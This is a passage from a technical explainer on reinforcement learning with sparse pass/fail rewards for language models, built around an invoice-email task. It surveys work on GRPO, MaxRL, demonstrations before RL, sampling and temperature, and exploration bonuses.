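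In the one-parameter model, supervised fine-tuning on the correct output amounts to increasing log p instead of p. *RL2ML* (2026) states the relation between the two gradients as ∇log p = (1/p) ∇p, so the factor of p cancels. Bay and Yearick also show that in this model, GRPO's average update approaches √(p(1 - p)) as groups become very large, which puts GRPO between the two. Solving the equation for each case gives these times to reach p = 0.5:

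| Quantity that sets the speed of θ | From p = 0.001 | From p = 0.1 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient of p | 1,013 | 13.3 | 76 |
| GRPO's average update, very large groups | 63 | 5.3 | 12 |
| Gradient of log p | 7.9 | 3.1 | 2.6 |

Each method would have its own learning rate in practice, so the ratios are more meaningful than comparisons down a column.

These times assume exact gradients, but a reinforcement learning run has to estimate the gradient of log p from its own attempts. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduces a method called MaxRL to do this. *RL2ML* describes the MaxRL estimator as the average of ∇log π(y) over the passing attempts, or zero if there are none. With N attempts, the average update is therefore pass@N times the average of ∇log π(y) over all passing emails. At p = 0.001 and N = 8, this is about eight times the ordinary gradient, while an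 exact calculation would give a thousandfold increase. Changing the objective makes better use of passing emails, but it doesn't help when every attempt fails.

Which obstacle matters more depends on whether the run is long enough to produce any passing emails. If it isn't, the choice of objective makes no difference. If it produces even a few dozen, progress will depend heavily on how much each one changes the model.

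### Runs with a reward of zero

Verma describes a training run in which the reward stayed at 0.000 for all 156 steps. The task was far too hard for the base model and the checker gave only 1 or 0, so every attempt in every group scored 0. Even with only one group of eight attempts per step, that would be 1,248 failures in a row, which puts the average success rate below about 0.24% by the 3/n rule. Verma now decides before each run how many steps without a mixed group to allow before stopping it.

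A run with mostly zero rewards can still be healthy. In another of Verma's runs, a 32-billion-parameter model trained on hard competition mathematics with eight attempts per problem. About 70% of the steps had zero reward and zero loss, and Verma had drafted the order to stop the run before noticing that the model was learning steadily, with an average reward of 0.48 on the mixed steps.

Those two figures suggest that the problems varied greatly in difficulty. If every problem had the same success rate and 70% of steps contained no success, the steps with a success would have an average reward of at most about 0.15. The actual average was much higher, so the successes came mainly from problems the model could already solve about half the time. The average reward alone would not have shown this, so Verma recommends also recording the shares of all-fail and all-pass groups.

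Other terms in the training objective can still change the policy while the reward is zero. *Parent-Guided Semantic Reward Model (PGSRM)* (2025) reports a word-categorisation task in which a model received a reward only for an exact match. Its reward stayed essentially at zero for 100,000 attempts, while the randomness of its outputs repeatedly fell almost to nothing and then jumped to its maximum. The reward hardly ever varied, so it can't have been guiding these swings.

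### Falling back to zero after early success

A model can also lose a reward it was earning regularly. Kumar, Areyan Viqueira and Greenwald (2026), in *Zero Collapse*, studied this in a simulated auction, where an agent bids for advertising space against a rival that always bids 5. The agent pays its bid if it wins and nothing if it loses, so the best bids are just above 5.

The agent began with bids of around 10, so it won from the start and could learn by paying less. Some updates then carried its bids below 5. Once nearly all of its bids were losing, the rewards were zero and the agent had no signal to bid higher again. With REINFORCE, the simplest policy gradient method, all three runs at one learning rate improved briefly and then collapsed to a reward near zero. Limiting the size of each update prevented the collapse in every REINFORCE run at the settings tested.

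Kumar and colleagues also tested whether adding a reference score, or baseline, would help. While the agent still wins some auctions, its average reward is positive, so a losing bid has a negative advantage and the update makes it less likely. In one set of runs, the baseline greatly reduced the number of sudden drops. Once winning bids have effectively disappeared, however, a baseline cannot give the update a useful direction. A learned baseline that has not yet fallen to zero can still produce updates, but these don't consistently bring the winning bids back.

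An inaccurate estimate can make an update favor the worse action. Kumar and colleagues examined an actor-critic method, in which a second network, the critic, estimates future rewards. Shortly before one collapse, a bid just above 5 was worth about 15 and a losing bid about 10. The critic's estimates implied values of about -5 and 0, so the update favored the losing bid. Limiting the size of the updates did not prevent every collapse with this method.

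The invoice reward is less likely to cause this kind of collapse, because every passing email scores 1 and the reward does not push a successful model toward emails that barely pass. That would change if the customer gave passing emails a little extra reward for every word below 120. The model would learn to cut words, and one update might go too far and remove the telephone number from nearly every email. Those emails would all score 0, and the model would again have to include the number by chance before it could earn any reward.

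## Choosing the starting model: pretraining and demonstrations

A model that starts with a higher success rate wastes fewer attempts and gets larger updates, so the first practical choice is which model to start with. Pretraining on ordinary text raises the success rate by moving probability from nonsense to plausible emails, and training on demonstrations, such as emails written by a clerk, raises it further by moving probability to emails that meet the ten requirements.

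On the earlier estimates, pretraining provides by far the larger increase in the chance of a passing email, from less than 10^-340 to about one in a thousand. A model that meets each requirement 90% of the time passes 35% of the time, a further increase by a factor of about 360. This second increase is much smaller, but it determines whether a typical group of eight attempts contains a success.

Few customers can pretrain a model, but they can choose among existing ones by sampling attempts from each on the same invoice prompts. Demonstrations help when the model they can afford rarely passes.

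### Evidence from machine translation

Researchers in machine translation faced this problem before today's language models existed. They first trained a model on sentences paired with human translations, so what they called pretraining consisted of demonstrations. They then used reinforcement learning, usually with BLEU as the reward, a score from 0 to 100 based on how many words and short phrases a translation shares with a human one.

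Choshen, Fox and colleagues (2019), in *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, pointed out that almost all possible sentences are wrong in a given context and so earn no reward. Starting from a pretrained model eases this problem, but the model puts most of its probability on a few tokens, so during training it rarely samples correct tokens to which it assigns low probability.

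One simulation tested how the correct token's starting rank affects whether REINFORCE can learn to prefer it. The model chose a single token from a vocabulary of 30,715, with starting probabilities taken from a real translation model. The correct token earned a reward of 2, the ten initially most likely tokens earned 1, and all others earned 0. REINFORCE made the correct token the most likely one within 100,000 steps only if it had started in second place, and failed when it had started third or fourth. When it had started lower, its probability barely rose even after a million steps, which the researchers estimated is roughly the length of a real training run. The simulation used a learning rate of 0.1, about a thousand times the usual value, because smaller rates produced no improvement.

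In the real translation model, the correct token ranked first in about two thirds of contexts. It ranked fourth or lower in about one sixth, and the simulation suggests that reinforcement learning could do little for those.

The simulated reward was less sparse than the invoice check because it also gave some reward to mediocre tokens. Training therefore reinforced those tokens before the correct one was sampled. The invoice check gives no reward for a mediocre email, so training doesn't reinforce it.

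Choshen and colleagues then trained a full German-to-English system. Reinforcement learning raised its BLEU score from 30.31 to 30.73. As a control, they repeated the run with a constant reward of 1 for every translation, and the score rose to 30.72. Almost none of the gain therefore seemed to depend on what the reward measured. They argue that REINFORCE, without a reference score, raises the probability of whatever it samples, and it mostly samples tokens that are already likely. This makes those tokens even likelier, which can slightly improve a translation by itself.

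Kiegeland and Kreutzer (2021), in *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, replied that the outcome depends on whether the model has anything left to learn from the reward. They tested this on two collections of translated text, WMT15 and IWSLT14. A model pretrained on IWSLT14 and then rewarded on the same data gained only about half a BLEU point with the best method. A model pretrained on WMT15 and then rewarded on IWSLT14, which was new to it, improved from 20.35 to 24.86 BLEU with policy gradients and to 27.08 with minimum risk training, which, much like GRPO, compares several translations of the same sentence. A constant reward produced no notable gain in either setting.

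They also found that correct tokens could climb from low ranks, especially with a higher sampling temperature or with an average reward subtracted. The 2019 result therefore depended partly on its set-up. Two other findings still support starting with demonstrations. Kiegeland and Kreutzer note that all their methods would fail from a random starting model, because it would never sample a translation with a nonzero reward. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the IWSLT14 translations reached 29.38, higher than any of the runs that learned from scores alone.

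### Making similar words share what they learn

*Reinforcement Learning with Large Action Spaces for Neural Machine Translation* (Yehudai, Choshen and colleagues, 2022), which shares three of the 2019 paper's four authors, tested whether the size of the vocabulary was to blame. A video game offers a handful of actions at each step, while a translation model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens and learns only about those it samples. In the first experiment, cutting the output vocabulary to 1,000 tokens raised the gain from reinforcement learning from 0.3 to 1.2 BLEU points, averaged over translation from German, Czech, Russian and Turkish into English. But the smaller vocabulary made the pretrained models worse, and after reinforcement learning they still scored lower than the models with a large vocabulary. From German, for example, they scored 23.23, compared with 25.67 for the large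 vocabulary.

Yehudai and colleagues' second method kept a full vocabulary of about 30,000 tokens but reduced the number of effectively different choices. The last layer of a translation model holds a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each token. If two tokens have similar embeddings, an update that makes one more likely also makes the other more likely. Yehudai and colleagues took the embeddings from BERT, a language model trained on much more text, and kept them fixed during reinforcement learning. These models scored 1.5 BLEU points higher on average than models trained with ordinary reinforcement learning and ordinary embeddings. Two professional annotators also preferred the BERT-based models' translations in all four languages.

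Before any rewards, the models with BERT's embeddings already led the finished ordinary models by about 0.8 of the 1.5 points. Reinforcement learning then added about 0.65 points, compared with 0.2 for the ordinary models. Better pretraining therefore improved the starting point and also made each reward more informative. In the invoice task, a model that represents "corrected invoice" and "revised invoice" in similar ways can learn about both phrases from a single email that passes.

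### What has changed since the translation studies

Current base models are trained on far more text and can follow written instructions, so they start closer to success on many more tasks. The scoring has changed too. Choshen and colleagues assumed exactly one correct token at each position, whereas thousands of differently worded emails can pass the invoice check. A correct token ranked fourth is a smaller problem when the tokens ranked first and second are also acceptable.

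The constant-reward result would not recur with GRPO, which gets no learning signal from a group of outputs with equal scores. Reinforcement learning can also raise a low success rate considerably, as it did on the hard mathematics problems that Qu and colleagues used.

The disagreement is now about what reinforcement learning with pass/fail rewards does. Some researchers hold that it teaches a model to solve problems it could not solve before. Others find that it mostly concentrates probability on answers the base model could already produce. Two recent theoretical papers formalize this dependence on the base model.

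### Coverage and the cost of searching

Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, distinguish the number of outputs that someone has to score from the number that the model has to generate. People often conflate the two. The second number includes outputs that nobody scores, and it sets a minimum for the running time.

They assume that training maximises the reward minus β times a penalty for moving away from the base model. Let π0 be the base model and π* the best policy under this objective. The coverage coefficient is the largest value, over all prompts x and outputs y, of

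C = π*(y | x) / π0(y | x)

It is large when the best policy relies on outputs that the base model rarely writes. For a single prompt with a pass/fail reward and success rate p, the best policy multiplies the probability of every passing output by the same amount:

C = e^(1/β) / (1 - p + p e^(1/β))

This is at most 1/p, and it approaches 1/p as β becomes small. For an invoice model with p = 1/1024, C is therefore at most 1,024, the average number of emails the model writes for each one that passes.

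Theorem 2.1 of the paper applies to any learning algorithm that meets certain conditions:

- The policies form a simple family, in which each one reweights the base model's outputs according to a weighted sum of d numerical features of the output.
- The best policy belongs to this family.
- The algorithm learns about the model only by sampling outputs and seeing their features.

In the worst case, such an algorithm must either score at least an eighth of all possible outputs or generate a number of samples at least proportional to the smallest of C, e^(1/(2β)) and e^(β²d/2). C is the smallest of the three when β is small and there are many features.

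The proof uses a case with one good output, which the base model rarely writes. An algorithm can find this output by sampling from the base model, which takes about C draws. It can instead try different settings of the d weights until one makes the output likely, but the number of settings it may have to try grows exponentially with d.

The number of scores needed can be much smaller. Since the reward depends on only d unknown weights, each well-chosen score also gives information about unscored outputs. An earlier method, XPO, needs a number of scores that grows with d² and does not depend on C, but no fast way of running it is known. SpannerSampling, an algorithm by Foster and colleagues, keeps the numbers of both scores and samples near the minimum possible. It samples many pairs of outputs from the base model and requests scores only for pairs whose features differ enough from those already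 scored. It then fits a model of the reward, uses it to pick promising outputs from further samples, requests scores for these and fits the model again.

This saving would help little with the invoice email, because a program can score each email with very little compute and nearly all the compute goes to generating them. The assumption about features is also hard to satisfy with a pass/fail check. Suppose the features recorded only which of the ten requirements an email meets. No weighted sum of ten yes-or-no features can equal 1 when all ten are met and 0 in every other case, so the features would have to include something close to "this email passes".

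The theorem still allows several ways to avoid the search. It describes the worst case, so particular tasks may be easier. It also does not cover algorithms that receive a good output from outside, such as an email written by a clerk. Foster and colleagues also show that if the best policy can be expressed as a token-by-token model from the same kind of family, an algorithm that explores one token at a time can replace C with a coverage coefficient for single tokens, which may be far smaller.

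### The base-model barrier

*Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu, 2026) studies a setting closer to ordinary training, but under stricter assumptions. Only the model's last layer learns, while the features from the earlier layers stay fixed. Each prompt has exactly one correct output. The paper also assumes a margin condition, which requires that the same set of weights can, on every prompt, score the correct next token at least γ above every alternative, provided all the tokens before it are correct.

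On prompts where the base model produces the correct output with probability α, they prove that a version of policy gradient can raise this probability to 1 - ε. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the number of scored attempts it needs is proportional to

(1/α + 1/ε) / γ²

The factor 1/α again matches the average number of samples needed to get one success, which is manageable when α is one in a thousand but infeasible when α is one in 10^30.

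The barrier concerns the average over many prompts. Suppose a base model passes at least 1% of the time on 95 of every 100 invoices and has practically no chance on the other five. Training can bring the average error down to 10% with a number of attempts that depends on 1/α = 100, where α is the 1% pass rate. Getting the error down to 1% requires progress on the other five invoices, and there the number of attempts can grow exponentially with the length of the output. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu prove that, in the worst case, the number of attempts must depend on the base model's likelihood quantile, the success rate that all but a fraction ε of prompts exceed, for any algorithm that learns only from scores of finished outputs.

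They illustrated the result with an artificial task in which the model writes 128 tokens from a vocabulary of 32. The prompts fell into 32 clusters. In four of them, the base model's chance of a correct output on a typical prompt was below 10^-12. Training improved those four only when the model received a score after every token, rather than one score for the finished output. With a score after every token, the number of scores needed in the worst case grows with the output length times the vocabulary size (here 4,096), rather than with the number of possible outputs (32^128, or more than 10^192).

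They also compared two real models, Qwen3-8B-Base and its post-trained version Qwen3-8B, on 500 mathematics problems with 64 attempts at each. Post-training raised the success rate on many problems, but neither model solved any of the hardest ones. This fits the theory but doesn't test it closely, because by the 3/n rule, a model that fails all 64 attempts could still have a success rate of almost 5%.

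These theorems leave open whether reinforcement learning can go beyond its base model. The lower bounds use specially constructed prompts and features for which training on some prompts barely helps with the rest. Training a real model changes all its layers, and learning to copy a telephone number from one invoice prompt should help with the next. The theorems also assume that only one output is correct, which makes success much rarer than for emails, where many wordings can pass.

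The same paper gives a good reason to use demonstrations. Under its assumptions, supervised training on correct outputs needs a number of examples proportional to 1/(γ²ε), and output length affects this number only through logarithmic factors. Once a search has found the correct output, the policy gradient update is the same as a supervised step on that output. Only the search requires exponential work, and a demonstration makes it unnecessary.

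### How far a few demonstrations go

Supervised fine-tuning directly raises the probability of each token in an example email, so the model can learn even when its own emails rarely pass. If a few examples raise the share of emails that include the telephone number from 2% to 80%, and nothing else changes, passing emails become 40 times as common.

Razin and colleagues tested supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning on the datasets where reinforcement learning had stalled because rewards hardly varied. On NarrativeQA, it raised the average training reward that reinforcement learning reached from 0.10 to 0.54. For some datasets, fine-tuning on examples for only 1% of the inputs, with 40% of the usual training steps, still allowed reinforcement learning to reach 96% of the reward it achieved after full fine-tuning. This shorter fine-tuning also left far fewer prompts on which every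 output earned nearly the same reward.

The models in these experiments were small, and they often failed by continuing the input text instead of answering a question about it. A few examples can quickly correct this misunderstanding. Examples may help less when a model understands the task but lacks the skill, such as when it cannot multiply 40 by 85.

Developers of much larger models also use demonstrations before reinforcement learning. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from 2025, learned from a small set of worked examples first, as *Entropy-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning via Adaptive Self-Distillation for Large Reasoning Models* (2026) notes. The survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls supervised fine-tuning essential when a model doesn't know the task or can't produce enough successes by itself, but warns that it may generalise less well than reinforcement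 learning.

Another option is to put the demonstration into the group as if the model had written it. A group of seven failures and one clerk's email then has nonzero advantages. Choshen and colleagues mention the objection that this can destabilise training by pushing the model toward outputs very different from anything it would write. Qu and colleagues tried LUFFY, a method of this kind, with human solutions to their hard mathematics problems and could not get it to train stably.

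### What close imitation costs

Reinforcement learning needs varied attempts, and imitation makes a model's attempts less varied. When Qu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Instruct on human solutions for several passes, it memorised them, and its outputs then varied too little for useful exploration. When they stopped early to prevent this, the outputs varied a great deal but did not reliably follow either the model's own way of reasoning or the human one.

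When Qu and colleagues fine-tuned on complete human solutions, the success rate on their hard problems was 2.0%, compared with 13.6% for reinforcement learning straight from the base model. The success rate on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, also fell, from 48.1% for the base model to 33.9%. In a milder version, each example joined the opening of a human solution to a successful ending written by the model itself. This gave 5.1% on the hard problems, so examples closer to the model's own style did less damage. Qu and colleagues had more success when they used part of a solution only as a prompt and never trained the model to imitate it.

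Human demonstrations should work better for invoice emails than for proofs. A clerk's email is much like what the model would write anyway, with the missing details filled in. A human proof is usually much shorter than the reasoning a model needs to solve the same problem, because it leaves out steps such as the false starts.

Other studies differ on how soon to stop fine-tuning on demonstrations. *GUI Exploration Lab* (2025), which trained models to navigate between screens in software, started reinforcement learning from models that had made between one and five passes through the demonstrations. The model with one pass began with lower rewards but learned faster and finished highest. *SignalReasoner* (2026) reports a similar result for small models solving math problems about wireless signals, where the last fine-tuning checkpoint was a noticeably worse starting point than an earlier one.

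By contrast, *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) reports that models gained little from reinforcement learning when fine-tuning stopped too soon. The gains jumped after about 2,000 fine-tuning steps and stayed high even when the models fitted the examples very closely. The task was to combine simpler skills, and a model that hasn't learned those skills has nothing to combine. Together, these results probably mean that imitation should continue until the model can do each part of the task, and that further imitation brings little benefit and some risk.

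The success rate after fine-tuning is not enough to choose a starting model. *PriFT* (2026) compared several fine-tuning methods and found that one, DFT, produced a stronger model than the standard method, but that this model gained less from later reinforcement learning, especially in pass@16.

Fine-tuning itself can also protect variety. *SED-SFT* (2026) adds a term that encourages diversity, but only at positions where the model has a real choice. In the invoice email, such a term could keep several opening sentences likely without encouraging alternatives to "400" after "$3,". *Entropy-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* reports that when fine-tuning preserves the model's ability to explore, fine-tuning first and then applying reinforcement learning gives better final results than mixing the two.

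### Example emails for the invoice task

The demonstrations should help the model handle invoices it has never seen. If the customer needed only the email about the 40 office chairs, one demonstration would be enough, because the model could memorise it.

None of these studies reports how many examples a task like this one needs. A reasonable start would be 50 different invoices with two correct emails for each, which would take a clerk about a day at five minutes an email. A leading model could also draft the emails. Every example should go through the checker before training, because the model will copy any mistakes. If a tenth of the examples leave out the telephone number, a model that imitates them perfectly will fail at least a tenth of the time.

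The facts in the examples need to vary most. If every example gave the total as $3,400, the model could learn to write "$3,400" regardless of the prompt. Names, dates, prices, quantities and deadlines should change, as should their order in the prompt. The examples should include both long and short company names, and some examples should come close to the 120-word limit.

The wording should vary too, which is why each invoice has two emails. One could open with the error and the other with the purchase order number. With only one pattern to copy, the model may stop producing other layouts, including some that would make it easier to fit every fact into 120 words. *Diverse Reasoning Paths Matter* (2026) argues for this kind of variety in mathematics, where earlier work had looked mainly at varied problems and much less at different solutions to the same problem.

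To decide when to stop, the customer can save a copy of the model after each pass through the examples and test each copy on invoices that were not in the training set. With groups of eight, about half the groups contain at least one passing email once the success rate reaches about 8%, which requires meeting each requirement about 78% of the time. The first copy to reach this level on most of the test invoices is a good candidate for reinforcement learning. If none does, the customer can use the counts for each requirement to decide what the next batch of examples should focus on.

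When choosing a starting point for GRPO, the pass rate on each invoice matters more than the average. Suppose one copy passes 20% of the time on every invoice, while a later copy always passes on 60% of invoices and never on the rest. The later copy has three times the average success rate and would be the better one to use without further training. But GRPO could not improve it, because every group would be all-pass or all-fail. The earlier copy would produce both passes and failures in 83% of its groups, so it could still learn from every invoice.

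## Sampling more attempts and more varied ones

A customer who has no example emails can let the model keep writing until one passes. With a success rate of p, this takes 1/p attempts on average, and about 3/p attempts for a 95% chance of at least one pass. A full-length invoice email is about 160 tokens. Suppose the customer's hardware generates 5,000 tokens per second by writing many emails at once. The cost is then:

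| | p = 0.001 | p = 10^-6 |
|---|---|---|
| Emails per pass, on average | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Emails for a 95% chance of a pass | 3,000 | 3,000,000 |
| Generation time per pass | 32 seconds | 9 hours |
| Generation time for 100 passes | 53 minutes | 37 days |

A clerk would need about a day to write 100 example emails. At p = 0.001 the computer is faster. Its passing emails are also already in the model's own style, which is an advantage for supervised fine-tuning. At p = 10^-6 the clerk is far cheaper.

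The two columns differ by only ten requirements. If the model meets each requirement half the time, its success rate is about 0.001 with ten requirements and about 10^-6 with twenty. *Learning from All-Failed Groups via First-Visit Coverage in Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (Yang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version for a task of H steps in which a fixed model takes each correct step with probability ε. The expected number of groups of K attempts before the first success is at least 1/(K ε^H), which grows exponentially with the number of steps.

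Brute-force sampling is the right choice when a program can check the outputs and the measured success rate is high enough to expect several passes within the budget. Much of the compute is spent before the first few passes. When Qu and colleagues trained a model on a single hard problem, the reward often stayed at zero until one lucky success, and learning then sped up quickly.

The extra attempts can go into larger groups, and *BroRL* (2025) gives a theoretical reason to do this. An update also changes the probabilities of unsampled outputs, which can lower the total probability of correct outputs. This side effect shrinks as the group grows, and in the paper's simulation large groups eliminated such drops.

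### Choosing which prompts get the attempts

All-fail groups contribute nothing to a GRPO update, so many training programs skip them. DAPO, a popular variant of GRPO, keeps sampling until it has filled the batch with mixed groups, which contain both successes and failures. For invoices with p = 0.001 and groups of eight, filling a batch of 32 mixed groups would take about 4,000 groups, or 32,000 emails.

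This kind of resampling can work well when successes are less rare. Yang and colleagues tried it on ALFWorld, a benchmark of household tasks that a model carries out through text commands. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, resampling reached a success rate of 84.9%, compared with 72.8% for GRPO. It added 10.5 hours of generation for that model and 43.6 hours for a 7-billion-parameter one.

Skipping a group of attempts that all fail loses no gradient, but replacing it with another group changes which prompts the model trains on. The batch fills with prompts the model sometimes solves, and the hardest ones drop out. Permanently removing a prompt after one all-fail group is worse, because a model with a 5% success rate on a prompt will fail eight times in a row about two thirds of the time.

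The opposite policy is to move attempts from easy prompts to hard ones. Suppose the model passes on one invoice half the time and on another 1% of the time, and there are 64 attempts to divide between them. An equal split gives the hard invoice a 27% chance of at least one pass. Giving it 56 attempts raises this to 43%, and the eight left for the easy invoice still include both passes and failures 99% of the time. However, the update for the easy invoice is noisier. If the hard invoice has a success rate of 10^-6, the extra attempts are almost certainly wasted.

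### Randomness in single tokens

More varied attempts might find a pass sooner than more attempts of the same kind. The simplest way to vary them is to raise the temperature, T, which enters the formula for turning the model's raw number z for each token into a probability:

probability of token i = e^(z_i/T) / (sum of e^(z_j/T) over all tokens j)

A temperature of T = 1 leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, and higher temperatures bring them closer together. In the earlier example of a 100-token email, 20 acceptable tokens share 99% of the probability at each position. If the other 49,980 tokens share the remaining 1% equally, the chance of an email with no unacceptable token is 37% at T = 1, 4.6% at T = 1.1 and 0.05% at T = 1.2. A real model spreads the 1% less evenly, so the chance would fall more slowly, and an email with odd words outside the names and figures can often still pass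 the invoice check. But the benefit of a higher temperature is also small. If the model has a 2% chance of starting the telephone number and otherwise ends the email, T = 1.1 raises that chance to only 2.8%.

Sampling only from likely tokens prevents most of the nonsense. Nucleus sampling, for example, keeps only the most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to, say, 90%. At the end of this email, that rule would leave stopping as the only option, so the telephone number would never appear.

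The useful differences between sampled emails are in content and layout. Replacing "Please send a corrected invoice" with "Kindly issue an amended invoice" changes several tokens but meets no new requirement. Putting the reference numbers in a short list might save enough words to fit every fact under the limit, and a formal signature block makes a telephone number much more likely. Choices like these depend on one or two tokens, and the rest of the email has to follow coherently. Raising the temperature adds randomness at every token, so it can also corrupt a figure such as "$3,400".

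An entropy bonus builds the same kind of randomness into training. Entropy here measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over the next token:

H = -(sum of π(token) × log π(token) over all tokens)

Training then maximises the expected reward plus β × H, where β sets the strength of the bonus. The bonus changes the model even when every attempt in a group fails, but it is then the only term acting on the policy, and it pushes "invoice", "bill" and "giraffe" toward equal probabilities.

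A higher clipping limit works on passing attempts instead. Training programs often limit how far one batch can change a token's probability. Let ρ be the token's new probability divided by its probability when the model wrote it, and let A be the advantage. The program maximises the smaller of

ρA and clip(ρ, 1 - ε_low, 1 + ε_high) × A

where clip keeps ρ between the two limits. With ε_high = 0.2, a token in a passing email gets no further push once its probability has risen from 1% to 1.2%. DAPO raises the upper limit so that rare tokens in successful attempts can grow faster. In an all-fail group A is zero, and the limit makes no difference.

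### Tests of added randomness

Razin and colleagues found that more randomness did not help on NarrativeQA, where higher learning rates had also failed. The default settings gave an average training reward of 0.101. Temperatures of 1.5, 2 and 2.5 gave 0.077, 0.060 and 0.044, and entropy bonuses with β at 0.01, 0.1 and 1 gave 0.080, 0.024 and 0.011. They had expected this, because making the gradient larger does not necessarily point it toward better outputs when there are so many possible outputs. In machine translation, a higher temperature helped correct tokens rise from low ranks, but there a mediocre output also earned some reward.

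Qu and colleagues ran a more direct test for sparse rewards, using Qwen3-4B-Instruct on problems it had failed 128 times. Ordinary reinforcement learning eventually earned some reward on about 6% of them. When they added an entropy bonus and a penalty for moving away from the original model, the share of problems with no success in eight attempts stayed about the same throughout training, while the model's entropy rose sharply early on and stayed high. Raising the clipping limit also increased entropy without solving more problems.

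The effect of clipping surprised Qu and colleagues, since nothing in that run rewarded randomness. They suggest that when a rare success does appear, one update is too small to make the whole solution likely. The update raises the probability of some tokens in the solution much more than others, often words such as "Wait" and "maybe", which can be followed by many plausible continuations. The model's old responses become less likely before it has learned the new solution, and repeated updates make this worse. Their results were very sensitive to the exact clipping limit, so a moderate increase may be harmless on easier problems.

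### Training for pass@k

Another idea is to reward the model for succeeding at least once in k attempts, which should encourage it to try different approaches. For a single prompt, the gradient of pass@k is

k (1 - p)^(k-1) × ∇p

This points in the same direction as the ordinary gradient. At a low success rate it is about k times as long, but it is still zero if p is zero.

The method that Qu and colleagues tested scores a group of n attempts with c successes. Each passing attempt gets a weight of k/n. Each failing attempt gets k/n times the chance that k - 1 others, drawn at random from the group, include a success. In a group of eight with one pass, the weights are:

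| k | Passing email | Each failing email | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.125 | 0 | 0.125 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.214 | 0.286 |
| 8 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

On the hard problems, the average success rate and the number of problems solved at least once both fell steadily as k rose. Qu and colleagues attribute this to the credit that failing attempts receive, which narrows the gap between success and failure. The table only partly supports this explanation. At k = 4 the gap is wider than in ordinary training, though a failing email gets 43% as much credit as the passing one. At k = 8 the gap disappears, so a group with a rare pass gives no more signal than an all-fail group once the average is subtracted. If no attempt passes, every attempt gets zero weight.

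### Giving rare successes more weight

MaxRL, the method that *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* introduced, also uses pass@k but gives failures no credit. It starts from a standard series for the logarithm:

log p = -[(1 - p) + (1 - p)^2/2 + (1 - p)^3/3 + ...]

Since (1 - p)^k is the chance that k attempts all fail, the gradient of log p is the sum of ∇pass@k / k over every k. Ordinary reinforcement learning keeps only the first term. Averaging over the passing attempts in a group of N gives the first N terms, which multiplies the ordinary gradient by

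(1 - (1 - p)^N) / p

At p = 0.001 this factor rises from about 8 for groups of eight to about 120 for groups of 128. A larger group therefore changes what the model is trained to maximise and also makes the estimate less noisy. The program subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by that average. If only one output in a group of eight passes, its advantage is 7, compared with 2.65 in GRPO.

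In one experiment, a model with about 3 million parameters learned to find paths through a million different mazes. MaxRL with 4 attempts per maze beat RLOO, a simpler policy gradient method, with 128 attempts, and MaxRL with 16 beat GRPO with 128. On a fixed set of grade-school mathematics problems, MaxRL improved more slowly at first but overtook the other methods after about 30 passes through the data. The researchers also trained two Qwen3 base models, with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, on about 50,000 mathematics problems. In seven of eight comparisons, MaxRL had a higher pass@k than both the base model and GRPO.

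These results are much better than those for pass@k training, but the starting points differed. Before the maze experiment, for instance, the researchers briefly trained the model with supervised learning so that it would sometimes succeed. MaxRL still makes no update when every attempt in a group fails, and it works only with binary rewards.

### Rewarding new states

A method has to use something other than the pass/fail score if it is to learn from an all-fail group. Yang and colleagues use the places an agent has visited. In ALFWorld, one failed attempt might open several cupboards while another opens the same drawer repeatedly. Their method, CovGPO, calculates the share of an attempt's steps that lead to an observation new to that attempt. Call this share P. In an all-fail group, the advantage becomes

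0.3 × (P - group average of P) / (standard deviation of P in the group)

If any attempt earns a reward, or if P barely varies, the method uses the ordinary advantage.

Yang and colleagues added CovGPO to three existing methods, using groups of eight. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, success on ALFWorld rose from 72.8% to 74.5% with GRPO, a gain smaller than the variation between GRPO's training runs. It rose from 86.7% to 92.2% with GiGPO, which also compares individual steps, and from 92.8% to 95.7% with HGPO, a refinement of GiGPO. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, GiGPO improved from 65.0% to 72.4%. Gains were mostly smaller for the 7-billion-parameter model, which fails less often.

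The signal's content, timing and strength all affect the result. Replacing P with random numbers in all-fail groups gave 83.6% on ALFWorld, worse than GiGPO alone. GRPO's result fell to 68.3% when the bonus stayed on after successes appeared, because a short, efficient success can visit fewer new places than a long failure. Strengthening the signal by raising the factor from 0.3 to 0.5 cut GiGPO's result from 92.2% to 78.3%.

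An attempt needs new observations to succeed in these tasks, but making them is weak evidence that it is close to success. Yang and colleagues took 246 pairs of failed attempts and let each attempt continue for 25 more steps. The attempts with higher coverage succeeded 4.5% of the time and the others 3.3%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

CovGPO can therefore learn even when no attempt in the group succeeds, but it needs an environment that responds to the agent's actions, and nothing responds while a model writes an email. If we count the text so far as the state, every token produces a new state, so P is 1 for every email and doesn't distinguish between them. The method would suit a different version of the invoice task, in which the model has to open the order, the delivery note and the supplier's contact page before it writes.

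### Rewarding new kinds of output

For text, researchers have looked for novelty in the model's hidden states, the lists of numbers it computes internally as it processes each token. Two emails with different wording but the same content should have similar hidden states. Tuyls, Foster and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models*, average the hidden states over an output to get one vector, h, and give each attempt in a group the bonus

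h^T Σ^(-1) h, where Σ = λI + (sum of h h^T over the group)

Here I is the identity matrix and λ is a small constant that keeps Σ invertible. The bonus is large when h points in a direction that few other attempts share. Suppose λ = 1 and seven of eight emails have the same vector of length 1, while the eighth has a vector of length 1 at right angles to it. Each of the seven gets a bonus of 1/8, and the eighth gets 1/2.

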